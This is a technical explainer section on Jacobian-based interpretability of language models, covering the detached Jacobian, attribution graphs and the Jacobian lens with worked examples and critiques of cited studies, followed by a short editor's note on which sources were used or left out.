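- The activation function SiLU, also called Swish, is xσ(x), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). A(x) is σ(x). In a gated layer, which multiplies the result by a second linear function of the input, A(x) includes the whole Swish output.
- Attention takes a weighted sum of value vectors, which are linear in the input. A(x) holds the attention weights.

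The detached Jacobian is computed by running the model on a prompt and taking derivatives while treating every A(x) as a constant. The name comes from PyTorch, a software library that calls this treatment "detach". There is one matrix Jᵢ⁺ for each token's embedding xᵢ, and the model's final output vector is the sum of the products Jᵢ⁺xᵢ.

Golden's later version, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, reports a relative error below 10⁻¹³ in double precision. It covers Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, and also demonstrates the method on DeepSeek, Phi, Mistral and OLMo models. The first version also included a compressed Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Its errors were about 10⁻⁶ in single precision and 10⁻³ in half precision. The error falls as the arithmetic becomes more precise, as one would expect if rounding were its only source.

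The ordinary Jacobian fails this test because, by the product rule, the derivative of A(x)x is A(x) plus a term for how A(x) changes with x. The detached Jacobian drops that second term. In a ReLU network, each neuron's factor is 0 or 1 and stays constant within a linear region, so the second term is zero and the two Jacobians are the same.

Normalisation divides a vector by its length, so (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8). The two terms of its ordinary Jacobian cancel when multiplied by the input x, giving zero, because stretching x doesn't change the output. The detached Jacobian holds the length fixed at 5, so it multiplies every entry by 1/5 and returns (0.6, 0.8) exactly. If the input doubles to (6, 8), the output stays at (0.6, 0.8). The ordinary Jacobian correctly predicts no change, while the detached one predicts that the output doubles.

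### SiLU: frozen factor and derivative compared

A single SiLU illustrates the difference between the two matrices. At x = 2, the output is 1.762 and the frozen factor is σ(2) = 0.881, which reproduces the output exactly when multiplied by the input (0.881 × 2 = 1.762). The derivative is σ(x) + xσ(x)(1 − σ(x)), which equals 1.091 at x = 2. The table compares the predictions of the frozen factor and the derivative for three moves, along with the integral of the frozen factor over the path.

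| Move from 2 to | Exact change | Derivative at 2 | Frozen factor at 2 | Integral of the frozen factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | −0.109 | −0.109 | −0.088 | −0.088 |
| 1 | −1.031 | −1.091 | −0.881 | −0.814 |
| 0 | −1.762 | −2.182 | −1.762 | −1.434 |

For the move to 1, the derivative is off by 6% and the frozen factor by 15%. Shorter moves make only the derivative more accurate. Even for very small steps, the frozen factor underestimates the change by about 19%, because it omits part of the slope. It can also get the sign wrong. Between x = −2 and x = −1.5, SiLU falls by 0.035, but the frozen factor at −2 predicts a rise of 0.060.

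Integrating the frozen factor along the path doesn't fix this. The integral of the derivative equals the exact change, −1.031, but σ(x) is the derivative of ln(1 + eˣ), so its integral is the change in that function, −0.814. With several inputs, the frozen factors may not be the derivative of any function, in which case their integral depends on the path.

The frozen factor exactly predicts the change in output when the input moves from 2 to 0. SiLU is zero at 0, so predicting this change is the same as reproducing the output at 2, and the frozen factor is the average slope between the two points. In a language model, the equivalent of the input 0 would be a prompt whose embeddings are all zero, and no real prompt has such embeddings.

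Freezing a factor can also predict outputs at other inputs more accurately than the derivative does. In the previous sections, treating a vector's length as constant gave the exact effect of a patch when the old and new vectors had the same length. Whether the lengths match depends on the new vector, so we couldn't have known it from how well the matrix reproduced the first output.

### Does the tiny reconstruction error support the explanation?

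The error of 10⁻¹³ confirms that the code implements the construction correctly, but not that the model is close to linear. The construction would give an equally small error for a model with much stronger nonlinearities, provided each operation had the form A(x)x.

We can reproduce one output without knowing anything about the network's inner workings. The matrix f(x)xᵀ/|x|² always gives f(x) when multiplied by x. For the small network at (2, 1), this matrix has rows (2, 1) and (3.2, 1.6), and it returns (5, 8) just as the Jacobian does. But for the move to (2, 1.5), it predicts a change of (0.5, 0.8), while the exact change is (−0.5, 2).

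This matrix is also a useful comparison for the detached Jacobian's singular vectors. A singular value decomposition splits a matrix into pairs of directions, each with a right singular vector in the input space, a left singular vector in the output space, and a singular value that measures how strongly they are connected. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Golden found that right singular vectors often correspond to words in the prompt, such as "bridge" and "Marin". Left singular vectors correspond to possible next words, such as "most" and "first". A few pairs account for most of each matrix, which Golden interprets as evidence that language models operate in very few dimensions.

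The matrix f(x)xᵀ/|x|² would give much the same result. It has only one pair of singular vectors, of which the right is the prompt's embeddings and the left points towards the model's predicted next words. Finding input words on one side and likely outputs on the other is therefore weak evidence about the computation in between. The singular vectors with smaller singular values are more informative, since they include words like "highway" and "exit" that are in neither the prompt nor the prediction. The layer-by-layer results are also more informative, as they show such words becoming readable only in the later layers.

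Golden also uses the matrices to steer models. The method takes the detached Jacobian of an intermediate layer for "The Golden Gate", multiplies it by the embeddings of a new prompt, and mixes the result into that layer's activation. When the new prompt was "Here is a painting of the", Qwen 3 8B continued with the Golden Gate Bridge. Golden reports one successful example from each of three models and takes these as support for the claim that the matrix captures real concepts.

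The matrix may well capture something about bridges, but the trials don't show that it predicts the model's behaviour on new prompts. The steering worked because the matrix gave a different activation for the painting prompt than the layer did. If the two activations had been the same, mixing them would have changed nothing.

### "Pointwise linear" and the choice of what to freeze

In the later version, Golden calls the mapping "pointwise" linear, as opposed to piecewise linear, and states that the detached Jacobian is accurate only at the input where it was computed. The Jacobian would be very different a short distance away. In the first version, Golden called the same property "locally linear", which is easy to misread because that term usually implies accuracy in some neighbourhood.

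Golden argues that this matters less for language models, because real prompts reach only isolated points in embedding space and there is little need to study the points between them. This is a good reason not to worry about vectors that match no token. But other prompts are also isolated points, and people usually want to know about those, for example whether the model would still output "Golden" if the prompt named a different county.

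The better defence is that the matrix describes how the model computed this particular output. With the attention weights and gates held fixed, the products Jᵢ⁺xᵢ add up to the output, and each product is the part that came through one token's embedding. This description doesn't depend on how well the matrix works for other inputs.

Even this account depends on which factors we hold fixed. Suppose a gated layer computes Swish(x₁)x₂, with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, so the output is 5.28. Golden freezes Swish(x₁), which gives x₂ all the credit for the output. But we could also write the product as x₁ times σ(x₁)x₂ and freeze the second part, which gives x₁ all the credit. Both versions reproduce 5.28 exactly. They also assign the same credit as the two paths that start at zero and change one input at a time, so choosing what to freeze raises the same problem as choosing a path.

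### Attribution graphs

The same kind of freezing is part of a widely used method for tracing what a language model does on a prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, train a "transcoder", a wide layer in which only a few units are active at a time, to imitate the model's multilayer perceptrons. Each unit, called a feature, ideally responds to a recognisable concept. For a given prompt, they then build a local replacement model:

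1. Replace the perceptrons with the transcoder.
2. Add the transcoder's errors on this prompt back in as constants.
3. Fix the attention weights and the denominators of the normalisation layers at their values for this prompt.

In the resulting model, the total input to each feature is the sum of contributions from earlier features, plus constants. Ameisen and colleagues hold the nonlinear parts fixed, compute these contributions from the Jacobian, and draw them as the edges of an attribution graph.

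The local replacement model's outputs match the original's exactly, but step 2 would ensure this even if the transcoder were useless, because the constants would supply everything it missed. Without the constants and the freezing, the top next token matched the original's on only 50% of test prompts, even with the largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the same construction, notes that the match holds only for the given input, because the error terms are specific to it.

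Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, but this comparison overstates the model's accuracy near the starting point. A first-order Taylor approximation has the right slope there, while a model with frozen factors may not, as the SiLU example showed. The frozen model is guaranteed to match the original output only at the starting point itself.

### Testing the graphs on the real model

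Ameisen and colleagues recognise that an exact match doesn't mean the two models work in the same way, so they also compare how the models respond to changes. In one test they switched off each feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured the effect on later features in the original model. The rank correlation between these effects and the influence the graphs predicted was 0.72. The graphs are therefore a good guide to which features affect which others, although this test doesn't check the sign or exact size of each effect.

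A second test made the same change in both models and compared how their activations changed. One layer later, the cosine between the two changes was about 0.8 and the normalised squared error was about 0.4. If the error is normalised by the squared length of the real change, these figures are consistent with a predicted change that has the right length but points about 37 degrees away from the real one. The relative error, as defined earlier, would then be about 63%.

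The errors compounded over further layers, and the predicted sizes became far less accurate than the directions. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation is the cause. This is plausible because the original model rescales an activation when a change makes it longer, while the frozen version keeps the extra length, as in the example with (6, 8). Their tests don't separate this error from the transcoder's own.

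Both tests also exclude any error from fixing the attention weights, because the researchers held them fixed in the original model too. They acknowledge that with the weights fixed, a feature's direct effect on another is almost certain to match the graph, so the test is informative about whether effects that pass through several features also match. In their case studies, they often had to set features to negative multiples of their normal values to change the output noticeably, and they chose the range of layers where the intervention had the largest effect. These results are therefore better evidence for the direction of an effect than for its size.

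### When the answer depends on attention

For some prompts, the frozen part is what needs explaining. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The attribution graph connects the earlier "Sally" to this prediction but doesn't show why the model attended to that word. The reason is probably that the earlier "Sally" also followed "Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases of this kind.

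Another of their examples is a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traces the answer "B" to the tokens of that option, but not to the model's stored information that the war ended in 1945. If we swapped the dates in options B and C, a model with that information would attend to C, but the frozen weights would still favour B. The graph reproduces the original answer exactly, but it would mislead anyone who used it to predict the answer to the reordered question.

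*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by explaining the attention weights in terms of pairs of features and adding these explanations to the graphs.

A test can also let attention respond. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) builds attribution graphs for image-generation models, with the same frozen attention and normalisation. To test a graph, the researchers rescale a feature while the model generates an image. The layer containing the feature uses the transcoder, but the rest of the model runs normally, including its attention. In ten of these experiments, people compared the images without knowing which ones the researchers had altered.

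One test involved correcting a colour that the model tends to give an object regardless of the prompt. Changing features chosen from the graph succeeded more often than changing the target feature alone. This is a stricter test of the graph than one that holds the attention weights fixed, because here they could change. The result shows that the graphs can identify useful features to change, even though their exact sums hold only for the original run. The comparison doesn't measure how closely the graph predicted the size of each change.

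## What is lost when Jacobians are averaged over many inputs?

The average of a network's Jacobian along the line between two inputs gives the exact change in output between them. An average over a dataset isn't guaranteed to do so, because the dataset's inputs may lie far from that line, and even those near it may be unevenly spread along it. But averaging over a dataset gives researchers one fixed matrix that they can apply to any input.

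In the small network from the first section, the path-averaged Jacobian between (2, 1) and (2, 4) weights the two Jacobians on the line by one third and two thirds, and gives the exact change, (1, 10). Averaging over a dataset that contains only these two inputs weights the two Jacobians equally. The resulting matrix has rows (2, 0) and (2.5, 3.5), and predicts a change of (0, 10.5). No dataset gives the right weights for every pair of inputs, because those weights depend on the pair.

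The size of the error depends on where the data lie. The earlier function, with a plateau on each side of a step at t = ½, rises by almost exactly 1 between t = 0 and t = 1. Its average slope is also almost exactly 1 if the data are spread evenly over that interval, but close to zero if all the data lie at the two ends. In the second case, the estimate misses nearly all of the change.

### An average that needed scaling up

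In 2023, Hernandez and colleagues used averaged Jacobians to study how language models get from a subject to a fact about it, such as from a country to its capital. They approximated this computation with a linear relational embedding,

o ≈ βWs + b,

where s is the subject's activation, o is the later activation that determines the answer, W is the average Jacobian over a few example subjects, b is a constant vector and β is a number. With β = 1, the output changed too little from one subject to another. They had to set β above 1 for the formula to predict facts well.

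Plateaus could cause such a shortfall, since the Jacobians at real activations would be small even where outputs differ widely. Normalisation can cause one too. Dividing a vector by its length leaves (1, 0) and (0, 1) unchanged. The Jacobian at (1, 0) keeps only the second entry of a change, and the Jacobian at (0, 1) keeps only the first. Their average halves every vector, so reproducing either output requires β = 2. With vectors spread evenly over d dimensions, however, the average multiplies a vector by 1 − 1/d, which is very close to 1 for a language model. Normalisation alone is therefore unlikely to explain a large β.

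A single β can correct the size of an estimate but not its direction.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens in 2026. It uses one averaged Jacobian per layer to turn an activation into a list of words. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, give its formula as

Jℓ = E[∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)],

where h(ℓ, t) is the residual-stream vector at layer ℓ and token position t. The average E runs over prompts, over positions t, and over every position t′ from t onwards. To read an activation, one multiplies it by Jℓ, applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding, and lists the tokens with the highest scores.

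An older method, the logit lens, applies the unembedding directly to a layer's activations, which is equivalent to replacing Jℓ with the identity matrix. This works near the output but often fails in earlier layers, where the activations are not yet in the output's coordinates.

Jacobians are averaged because, as Yan and colleagues explain, the top tokens are meant to describe what an activation tends to make the model say across contexts, not in just one. A Jacobian from a single prompt is exact for tiny changes on that prompt, but it may not apply to other prompts.

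The readout is also approximate because the lens multiplies Jℓ by the whole activation h, as if h were a small change. The exact output is the output at zero activation plus the product of h and the Jacobian averaged along the path from zero to h. The lens is not guaranteed to reproduce the output for any prompt, unlike the detached Jacobian, which reproduces the output for the prompt it was computed from.

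Second, averaging over later positions changes the size of the estimate. Suppose a change in an activation moves the final vector by 1 at its own position and by 0 at each of the next nine. The average is 0.1, which is wrong for all ten positions.

Yan and colleagues found that the positions contribute very unequally. In Qwen3-8B, a small share of position pairs accounted for most of the total squared size of the Jacobians. They built versions of the lens that average only the largest Jacobians, and counted how many combinations of layer and position had a known intermediate concept among their top ten tokens. Over six tasks, the full average scored 18.7. Keeping the largest 20% raised this to 22.1, but keeping only 1% lowered it to 16.5. On two-step factual questions, none of the size-based selections beat the full average. The full average therefore seems to include some noise, but not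 everything outside the largest Jacobians is noise.

### The average slope and the line of best fit

An averaged Jacobian can also be the best linear summary of a function over a whole dataset. Yan and colleagues show that this is so when the activations have a Gaussian (normal) distribution. For one variable h with mean 0, variance 1 and density p, the proof takes a few lines. The normal density satisfies p′(h) = −h·p(h), so integrating by parts gives

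E[f′(h)] = ∫ f′(h)p(h) dh = −∫ f(h)p′(h) dh = E[h·f(h)].

The right-hand side is the covariance of h and f(h). Because h has variance 1, it is also the slope of the least-squares line, the straight line with the smallest mean squared error. For vectors, the same argument gives

E[J(h)] = Cov(f(h), h) Cov(h)⁻¹.

The best linear fit can still be poor. Yan and colleagues define the nonlinear error as the mean squared error of the least-squares line. For f(h) = h², with h normally distributed with mean 2 and variance 1, the average slope is 4, the least-squares line is 4h − 3, and the nonlinear error is 2.

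The lens omits the constant term in this line, which changes its prediction. At h = 2, the function equals 4 and the least-squares line gives 5, but the lens multiplies the slope by the input and gives 8. Even for perfectly Gaussian activations, then, the lens matches the least-squares line only in slope.

For non-normal distributions, the average slope and the least-squares slope can differ. Yan and colleagues define the non-Gaussian error as this difference. If f(h) = h³ and h is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the average slope is 1 but the least-squares slope is 0.6. A normal distribution with the same mean and variance would give 1 for both. The difference is larger for data at the two ends of the plateau function, where the least-squares slope is almost 1 and the average slope is close to zero.

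In Qwen3-8B, both errors shrank as the chosen layer approached the output. Yan and colleagues use this trend to explain why the lens fails in early layers. The trend is expected because less computation remains after a later layer. At the target layer itself, the Jacobian is the identity and both errors are zero.

Their formula for the combined error is less convincing because it adds a squared slope to a squared output. The squared output is the nonlinear error, and the squared slope is the sum of the squared entries of D, the difference between the two slopes. D actually contributes the average of |D(h − μ)|² to the mean squared error, where h is the activation vector and μ is its mean. This equals the sum of D's squared entries only if the activations are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. In the cubic example, the true mean squared error with the average slope is 0.076, while the formula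 gives 0.183.

*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) objects to the Gaussian assumption because activations in transformers have heavy tails, and a few are orders of magnitude larger than the rest.

Even with Gaussian activations, the average Jacobian can differ from the least-squares slope, because the final vector depends on the rest of the prompt as well as on h. Suppose the output is h + c, where c comes from the other tokens, h and c each have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.5. Changing h alone by 1 changes the output by 1, so the average Jacobian is 1. The least-squares slope is 1.5, because c tends to be larger when h is larger. In this example, the average Jacobian is the right choice for predicting the effect of an intervention on h, since the least-squares slope also includes the associated change in c.

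### The error for one actual change

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *J-Comm*, derive the error of the averaged Jacobian for a particular change. They use the lens to pass information between two language models. The first sends scores for 32 tokens at each of several positions. The second uses its own lens to turn these scores into vectors, which it adds to its activations in a middle layer.

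Let F be the function from the edited activations to the final activation, r the original activations and δₜ the vector added at position t. The exact change in the final activation minus the change that the lens predicts is

e = ∫₀¹ Σₜ [∂F/∂rₜ(r + θδ) − Jℓ] δₜ dθ.

This is the integral for the linearisation error from the second section, with the averaged Jacobian in place of the Jacobian at the starting point. For a change at one position, it splits into two parts:

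e = [J(r) − Jℓ]δ + ∫₀¹ [J(r + θδ) − J(r)]δ dθ.

The error from using an averaged Jacobian on a single prompt comes from the difference between the average and that prompt's own Jacobian, plus the ordinary linearisation error. For a change δ, Wang and colleagues bound the total by η|δ| + ½L|δ|², where η limits the difference between the two Jacobians and L limits how fast the Jacobian changes along the path. As δ shrinks, the second term becomes negligible relative to the size of the change but the first does not, so an averaged Jacobian can be wrong by the same percentage however small the change is.

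Their example is the function F(r₁, r₂) = (2 + r₁ − 2r₁², r₂). The slope of the first output with respect to r₁ is 1 − 4r₁, which is −3 at r₁ = 1 and 5 at r₁ = −1. The Jacobians at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) average to the identity matrix, so the predicted change in output equals the change in input. The table compares three estimates for a move of (0.2, 0.1) from (1, 0).

| Jacobian | Predicted change | Error in the first output |
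|---|---|---|
| Average over the two inputs | (0.2, 0.1) | −0.88 |
| At the starting point | (−0.6, 0.1) | −0.08 |
| Averaged along the path | (−0.68, 0.1) | 0 |

The Jacobian averaged over the dataset has the wrong sign for the first output. Replacing the Jacobian at (1, 0) with this average accounts for 0.80 of the error. Wang and colleagues present the example as an illustration of nonlinearity along the path, but that nonlinearity accounts for only the remaining 0.08.

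An error in the predicted change doesn't always alter the top token. Wang and colleagues prove that the lens predicts the top token correctly whenever the error vector is no longer than a certain bound. The bound is the smallest value, over all competing tokens, of the predicted top token's lead in predicted score divided by the distance between the two tokens' output vectors. The theorem doesn't give the size of the error, so the guarantee is useful only if that size is known from elsewhere.

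The experiments give some evidence that lens directions carry useful information from one model to another. When Qwen3-8B sent lens vectors to Llama-3.2-3B, Llama answered an average of 75 out of 198 difficult science questions correctly. It answered 71 without the lens vectors and 69 with vectors from a different question. These differences are small, and better answers don't show that the vectors changed the activations by the predicted amount.

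### Effects that cancel in the average

Averaging favours directions that have the same effect everywhere. Ostrow and colleagues make this precise by splitting the size of the averaged response to a direction v into three factors:

|Jv| = a(v) · ρ_τ(v) · ρ_c(v).

Here J is the averaged Jacobian and a(v) is the average size of the response to v. The factor ρ_τ measures how well the responses at different later positions agree, and ρ_c measures how well they agree across contexts. Both lie between 0 and 1. If a direction moves the output by (1, 0) in half of all contexts and by (0, 1) in the other half, the average response is (½, ½), which has length 0.71, so ρ_c is 0.71. If the two responses are (1, 0) and (−1, 0) instead, they cancel, so ρ_c is zero and the direction disappears from the average even though it moves the output in every context.

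In the example from *J-Comm*, the first coordinate has slopes of −3 and 5. Their absolute values average 4, but the slopes themselves average 1, so averaging cancels three quarters of the effect.

Ostrow and colleagues conclude that an average Jacobian need not behave like any of the Jacobians in it. They compared the singular values of individual and averaged Jacobians halfway through four language models, and found that the two could differ greatly. They also measured the three factors on text they had not used to build the lens. All three fell steadily from the lens's strongest directions to its weakest. The directions are ranked by the product of the factors, so the product has to fall in this way, apart from differences between the two sets of text, but the individual factors could have behaved differently.

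A direction's rank in the lens also doesn't indicate how much activations vary along it. Ostrow and colleagues prove that a strong direction can account for almost all of the variation or almost none. A concept missing from the readout may therefore be absent from the activation, or present with effects that depend on context.

### Local and averaged Jacobians compared

Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026), in *How to Track Your Tangent Space*, tested replacing the lens's average Jacobian with the exact Jacobian for each prompt. They used six sets of prompts for which they knew what the model should be representing, such as an intermediate result in arithmetic or the correct spelling of a mistyped word. The table gives the share of prompts on which a token for this content ranked first or in the top ten, and the median rank averaged over the six sets. The last two columns compare the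 readout with the model's actual output by KL divergence (lower is better) and cosine (higher is better).

| Model and Jacobian | First | Top ten | Median rank | KL | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 7B, averaged | 19.5% | 40.7% | 462 | 10.4 | 0.41 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B, local | 29.5% | 41.4% | 466 | 6.8 | 0.37 |
| OLMo-2 7B, averaged | 20.4% | 50.7% | 251 | 7.3 | 0.49 |
| OLMo-2 7B, local | 28.6% | 39.3% | 461 | 4.1 | 0.40 |
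| LLaMA-3.2 3B, averaged | 30.5% | 60.4% | 24 | 4.7 | 0.61 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B, local | 23.8% | 48.3% | 187 | 3.3 | 0.52 |

The local Jacobian comes closer to the model's output by KL divergence in all three models, and the averaged Jacobian comes closer by cosine similarity. Which one does better also depends on the kind of prompt. In Qwen, the median rank for intermediate results in arithmetic was 1 with the local Jacobian and 35 with the averaged one, while for prompts in several languages it was 53 with the local Jacobian and 6 with the averaged one. Mackey and colleagues suggest that details of the individual prompt add noise to the local Jacobian.

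The comparison multiplies each matrix by the whole activation, so it doesn't measure how well either matrix predicts the effect of a change. A local Jacobian can be exact for small changes and still do badly in this comparison, as the normalisation example in the previous section showed.

Mackey and colleagues also split each Jacobian into two parts before averaging. One part covers the directions in which they estimate real activations vary, and the other covers the rest. With only the realistic directions, the share of prompts with a target token ranked first fell from 20.5% to 12.7% in Qwen, from 22.4% to 6.2% in OLMo and from 33.7% to 14.3% in LLaMA. With only the remaining directions, the shares were 14.6%, 23.7% and 35.0%, respectively. In the later layers, much of the realistic part cancelled out in the average.

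The lens depends heavily on how the network responds to changes that its activations rarely undergo. Mackey and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, two functions can agree on all realistic activations and still have different lens readouts. The exact change in output between two real activations depends only on the outputs at those two points, so it doesn't have this problem.

In their results, the averaged Jacobian clearly improves on the logit lens only in Qwen. Over all prompts, the median rank of the target was 24 with the Jacobian lens and 39 with the logit lens in Qwen, 14 and 10 in OLMo, and 5 and 6 in LLaMA.

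An informal replication on GPT-2 found no advantage for the Jacobian lens over the logit lens. The logit lens ranked the model's own next token higher at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. Building the Jacobian lens from 150 text sequences instead of 30 didn't change the result. Next-token prediction is not the Jacobian lens's purpose, but the lens also did worse than the logit lens on tokens further ahead, which should suit it better. The logit lens is known to work unusually well on GPT-2, so the result may not extend to other models.

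### Testing the lens against a path integral

The formula from *J-Comm* suggests a direct test of how much the averaging costs. It needs two prompts and one layer:

1. Save the activations a and b at the same token position in the two prompts, and let δ = b − a.
2. Run the first prompt with b in place of a, and record the exact change in the final activation, averaged over that position and all later ones.
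3. Compute the lens's prediction, Jℓδ.
4. Compute the local estimate, J(a)δ, averaged over the same positions.
5. Integrate the Jacobian along the line from a to b, and check that the result matches the exact change.

The error from averaging over contexts is the local estimate minus the lens's prediction. The rest of the lens's error comes from linearisation, and the path integral shows where along the path it arises.

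The two errors can cancel, so the lens could be more accurate than the local Jacobian. This would happen on the plateau function with evenly spread data. The test should therefore report each error separately, and their sum.

Repeating it over many pairs would also show whether the lens needs scaling up, as the linear relational embeddings did. If Δ is the exact change for a pair, the factor that minimises the total squared error is

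β = Σ (Jℓδ · Δ) / Σ |Jℓδ|²,

with both sums over all pairs. If the error stays large with the best β, the averaged Jacobian gets the direction of the change wrong, or the right factor varies from pair to pair.

---

*This note is for the editor and isn't part of the section.*

I did not use S1 because it is a copy, from another address, of a paper that the researcher's note says was refused as "not to be used", with an instruction not to look for it elsewhere. I described the lens from the papers that study it, so the original paper's intervention tests and stated limits are missing. They can be added if the refusal doesn't cover the work itself. If it does, the first section's mention of the paper may need to change too.

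The passage on Hernandez and colleagues rests on your brief and general knowledge, because I had no page for their paper. I found no reply to the GPT-2 replication in the pages supplied. Nobody searched for an existing path-integral test of the lens, so I left out whether one exists.
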